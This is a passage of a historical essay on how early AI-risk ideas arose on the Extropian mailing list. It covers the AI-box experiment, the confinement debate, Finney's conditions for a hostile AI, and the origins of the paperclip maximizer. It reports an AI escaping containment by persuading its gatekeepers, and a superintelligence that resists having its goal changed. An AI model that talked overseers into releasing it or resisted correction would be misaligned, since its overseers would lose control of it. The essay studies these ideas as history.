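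Moravec argued that sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would threaten humanity, and that a more capable culture would have a better chance of surviving it. That is a reason to build intelligent machines eventually, but not to hurry, since a large asteroid may not arrive for millions of years. Yudkowsky and Bostrom made the argument urgent by naming nanotechnology as the threat instead of rare natural disasters. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010.

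In his 1994 article "If Uploads Come First", Hanson pointed out that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, so uploads might be easier to create than AI. Because copies would be cheap, their numbers would grow and their wages would fall towards the cost of running them. Bostrom's "hobbyists" in "Existential Risks" die out in a similar competition. Hanson's article is a likely source, since the two men knew each other's work, but Bostrom thanks Hanson for his comments without saying what they were about.

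The clearest debt in the table is to Hugo de Garis. On 28 August 1997, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) told the list about a *Wired* interview with de Garis, who was building an artificial brain of a million neurons and planned to use simulated evolution to make it intelligent. De Garis expected the "Cosmists" to flee into space to build their superior machines. The "Terrans" would pursue and try to destroy them, so the Cosmists would quickly need weapons of their own. In this scenario the danger comes from people fighting over the machines rather than from the machines' own goals, which may be why Bostrom dropped it when he revised his forecast.

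### Confinement and the AI-box experiment

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that both thinking machines and self-copying machines could threaten humanity. He also proposed confining the thinking machines, and Vinge named Drexler when rejecting that proposal in 1993. Yudkowsky cited two of Drexler's books in "Creating Friendly AI", and Bostrom cited *Engines of Creation* in 2003, but for what nanotechnology could do.

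In 2002 Yudkowsky tested confinement himself. He describes this *AI-box experiment* in a podcast transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). A man on a mailing list had said he could always refuse to let an AI out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in an online chat, with the man as its gatekeeper, and to pay him $10 if he had not released it after a couple of hours. The man later posted a signed message saying he had let Yudkowsky out. The person who ran the mailing list still thought that even a superintelligence could not persuade him, so Yudkowsky played against him too, with the same result.

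Bostrom cited the experiment in 2003 as "preliminary experimental evidence" that an AI with only a text link could persuade its handlers to release it. He had suspected since 1996 that a machine might escape by influencing people, so he did not get the idea from Yudkowsky. The evidence is limited because there were only two games, Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, and both gatekeepers knew they were releasing a man rather than a machine that could kill them. Still, the experiment shows that people can be wrong about what will persuade them. Yudkowsky persuaded both gatekeepers when he was 22, which makes it easier to believe that a superintelligence could do the same.

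### List members on the danger of AI, 1999–2000

In March 1999, the month Bostrom and Yudkowsky's debate ended, another member also challenged Yudkowsky's trust in superintelligence. He argued that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat because people could not predict it. A rational person, he wrote, would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic only one person could ever become a Power, and everyone should start sabotaging everyone else. On 25 March Yudkowsky acknowledged that others had to consider whether even advanced Powers might depend on how they started, but he maintained that with enough superintelligence he would reach the same truth whatever ideas he began with.

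Eugene Leitl went further, writing in September 2000 that he would use nuclear weapons against individual laboratories if they posed a convincing threat to the world. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, posted on 29 September, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl would bomb researchers who had devoted considerable effort to "Friendliness" and thought their chances were as good as they would ever get. The post supports Yudkowsky's later statement that he started writing about Friendliness that month.

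Within an hour, Yudkowsky added that he was not enthusiastic about trusting the competence of whoever built the first AI. He thought coercion would only make things worse.

Leitl defended his position by comparing the two possible mistakes. If he was wrong, some researchers would die, but if the researchers were wrong, the AI might spread through space and kill the inhabitants of planets across millions of light years. On 1 October Yudkowsky gave two answers. First, bombing the laboratory could leave the Earth without protection against self-copying machines, so everyone might die from Leitl's mistake too. Second, if a single planet could cause destruction on that scale, and there were that many aliens within range, one of them would already have destroyed us. He concluded that only the Earth was at stake.

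Yudkowsky's second answer reduces the number of possible victims, but they still include everyone on Earth. His first is better because it shows that stopping an AI project also has risks. It applies only if the AI would protect people, which Leitl doubted. Leitl replied that he would also bomb anyone likely to create self-copying machines. He thought they were lucky to be discussing this decades before anyone could build such things.

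The next day Finney listed what has to be true for an evolved AI to destroy humanity:

- The method produces an AI at all.
- The AI does not get stuck while improving itself.
- It wants to wipe people out.
- It succeeds.
- This is a bad thing.

Finney doubted that an AI could keep improving itself, because a more intelligent brain might be so much more complex that it would have a harder time improving itself. He thought a hostile AI might prefer to use people as tools, and he wrote that "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence." He also wondered whether replacing humanity with a more conscious and perceptive form of life would be entirely evil, though he did not recommend it.

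Finney's list is a good argument against bombing people over a distant prediction, but it does not show that the risk is negligible. If each of the first four conditions has a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 6.25%. With six billion people alive in 2000, that is an expected loss of 375 million lives. His third condition is also stronger than necessary, since an AI can kill people without wanting them dead, as Yudkowsky explained a few months later.

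On 2 October Leitl asked Yudkowsky to reconsider whether his project would produce what he intended, especially if it used evolutionary algorithms. Yudkowsky read the warning and replied the same day. In "Creating Friendly AI" he wrote that creating AI by directed evolution is unsafe. Leitl may have influenced him, but Yudkowsky had started writing about Friendliness before this exchange and may already have reached that conclusion.

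Four years later Yudkowsky considered whether arguing with the Extropians had caused his early mistake about whether superintelligences would be benevolent, and thought he would have made it anyway. When he was younger, his parents and others had told him repeatedly that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He believed this was false of people, and had defended his view so often that he wrongly applied it to AI. He did not say whether anyone on the list had helped him correct the mistake.

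### Who first used the paperclip example?

The field's best-known example, an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, appeared slightly later than the other texts. The earliest known reference is Yudkowsky's post to the Extropian list on 11 March 2003. He mentions a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", but does not explain the example or present it as new.

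Bostrom presented "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and put it on his website about a week later. He used the example twice:

- To illustrate that a superintelligence need not have human motives, he described one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal.
- To illustrate how a project could fail, he described well-meaning programmers who make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The result is a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

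In the same paper, Bostrom cited "Creating Friendly AI" when he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, but he did not credit anyone for the paperclip example. Yudkowsky's post appeared four and a half months before the conference, but Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it, and he could have finished the paperclip passage before March.

When Harris asked in 2018 whether the paperclip example came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but added that it could still be Bostrom. Someone had searched the archive of the mailing list where the example probably originated and found that Yudkowsky was the first to say "paperclips" there. In February 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message he remembered writing, but nobody is known to have claimed the money.

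Yudkowsky recalled in the podcast that he had been answering someone who asked what right people had to constrain minds more intelligent than their own, and who thought such minds would surely create something worthwhile. He replied that an AI might end up with a more or less random goal, best satisfied by molecules that happened to be shaped like paperclips. He complained that others had turned this into a story about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. He said no researcher would be foolish enough to give a superintelligence that task, and that the real difficulty was giving it any particular goal and making sure it kept that goal.

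Writers on AI now distinguish *outer alignment* failures, in which people give the AI the wrong goal, from *inner alignment* failures, in which they try to give it one goal and it ends up with another. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* attributes the inner alignment version of the paperclip maximizer to Yudkowsky's later statements. Its editors renamed the AI because "squiggles" fit that version better and do not suggest that anyone asked for paperclips.

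The two men's examples differ less than this suggests. Bostrom wrote that the programmers meant well and made a mistake in the goal system, which could describe either kind of failure. He did not write that they wanted paperclips or had told the AI to make them. Yudkowsky's surviving post does not describe how the AI got its goal, so it is not evidence for or against his memory of what he originally meant.

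The encyclopedia has credited different people with the paperclip example over the years. In an older version, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the example was "First described by Bostrom (2003)". The revisions shown in Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* remove a claim that Bostrom and Yudkowsky first discussed it in conversation, and say instead that Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the Extropian list. The present wording is right about the earliest known use. The "First described" wording is also defensible, since Bostrom's paper is the earliest surviving explanation of the example.

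The idea that a superintelligence can have a pointless goal matters more than the paperclips. Bostrom had illustrated it with park benches in 1998. In the podcast, Yudkowsky defended the idea by imagining that a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would make paperclips very efficiently, and would also grow food and do research so that they could make more. He argued that an AI could make the same plans because it wanted paperclips for their own sake. He called this claim the *orthogonality thesis* and thought Bostrom had named it.

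### Yudkowsky, Bostrom or a group?

Later histories differ in whom they treat as the originator. The best argument for crediting Yudkowsky is that he co-founded an institute to build a safe AI and wrote the first book-length design for one. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, an academic history, treats him and Bostrom as the two leading researchers of the field's second era. It begins its account of Yudkowsky's work with the institute and describes the institute's mission as building safe advanced AI. That description fits the autumn of 2000, when Yudkowsky was writing about Friendliness, better than it fits July, when the institute was founded.

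Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* also starts a new period in 2000, which it calls the birth of the field. Its summary of the previous fifty years names Good, Vinge and the computer scientist Bill Joy. The year 2000 is a reasonable starting date for organised work, but Bostrom had already warned about a malicious machine and debated its goals with Yudkowsky.

Muehlhauser also wrote a companion history with almost the same title, *AI Risk and Opportunity*. Some readers thought it made Bostrom, Hanson and especially Yudkowsky sound like great figures in a school textbook. One reader suggested replacing the heading about Yudkowsky with a summary of what he contributed.

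The case for crediting Bostrom rests mainly on the 1998 debate, since Yudkowsky later accepted that people would have to build good motives into a superintelligence. Wei Dai and others have since drawn attention to the posts from that debate. One reader thought that Bostrom was pointing in the right direction and Yudkowsky in the wrong one, but that neither yet understood the problem as people do now. That is a fair judgement of their views in 1998, but Bostrom is not known to have written the paper on controlling a superintelligence that he planned for that Christmas. By 2001, Yudkowsky had worked out in much more detail how an AI might accept correction.

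*The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of a book published in 2025, credits Bostrom with the paperclip example and says he imagined an AI with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output. Yudkowsky complained about this version, and it is not in Bostrom's paper either. In the paper, the superintelligence builds the factories rather than starting in one. The chapter is right that Bostrom was already writing about existential risks in 2001.

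Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In its final section, they discuss how to create AIs more intelligent than people and ensure that they use their intelligence for good. Because the chapter is joint work, it cannot show which of them thought of an idea first.

Muehlhauser used his timeline to argue that the ideas did not appear all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men", but developed over decades as they passed from person to person. The dates support a gradual development, since six of the nine earlier statements in the table are from before 1990. It is harder to prove that the ideas passed from person to person, because only de Garis is cited for the idea in question, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have worked out some of the others for themselves.

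Muehlhauser ended the timeline in 1993, partly because he believed that the Extropian list was private before 1998. A reader pointed out that the public archive included posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser answered that he had probably got the year wrong. The posts from those two years are good evidence for his view, because in them Hanson, Sullivan, Clemmensen and others tested Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas in public.
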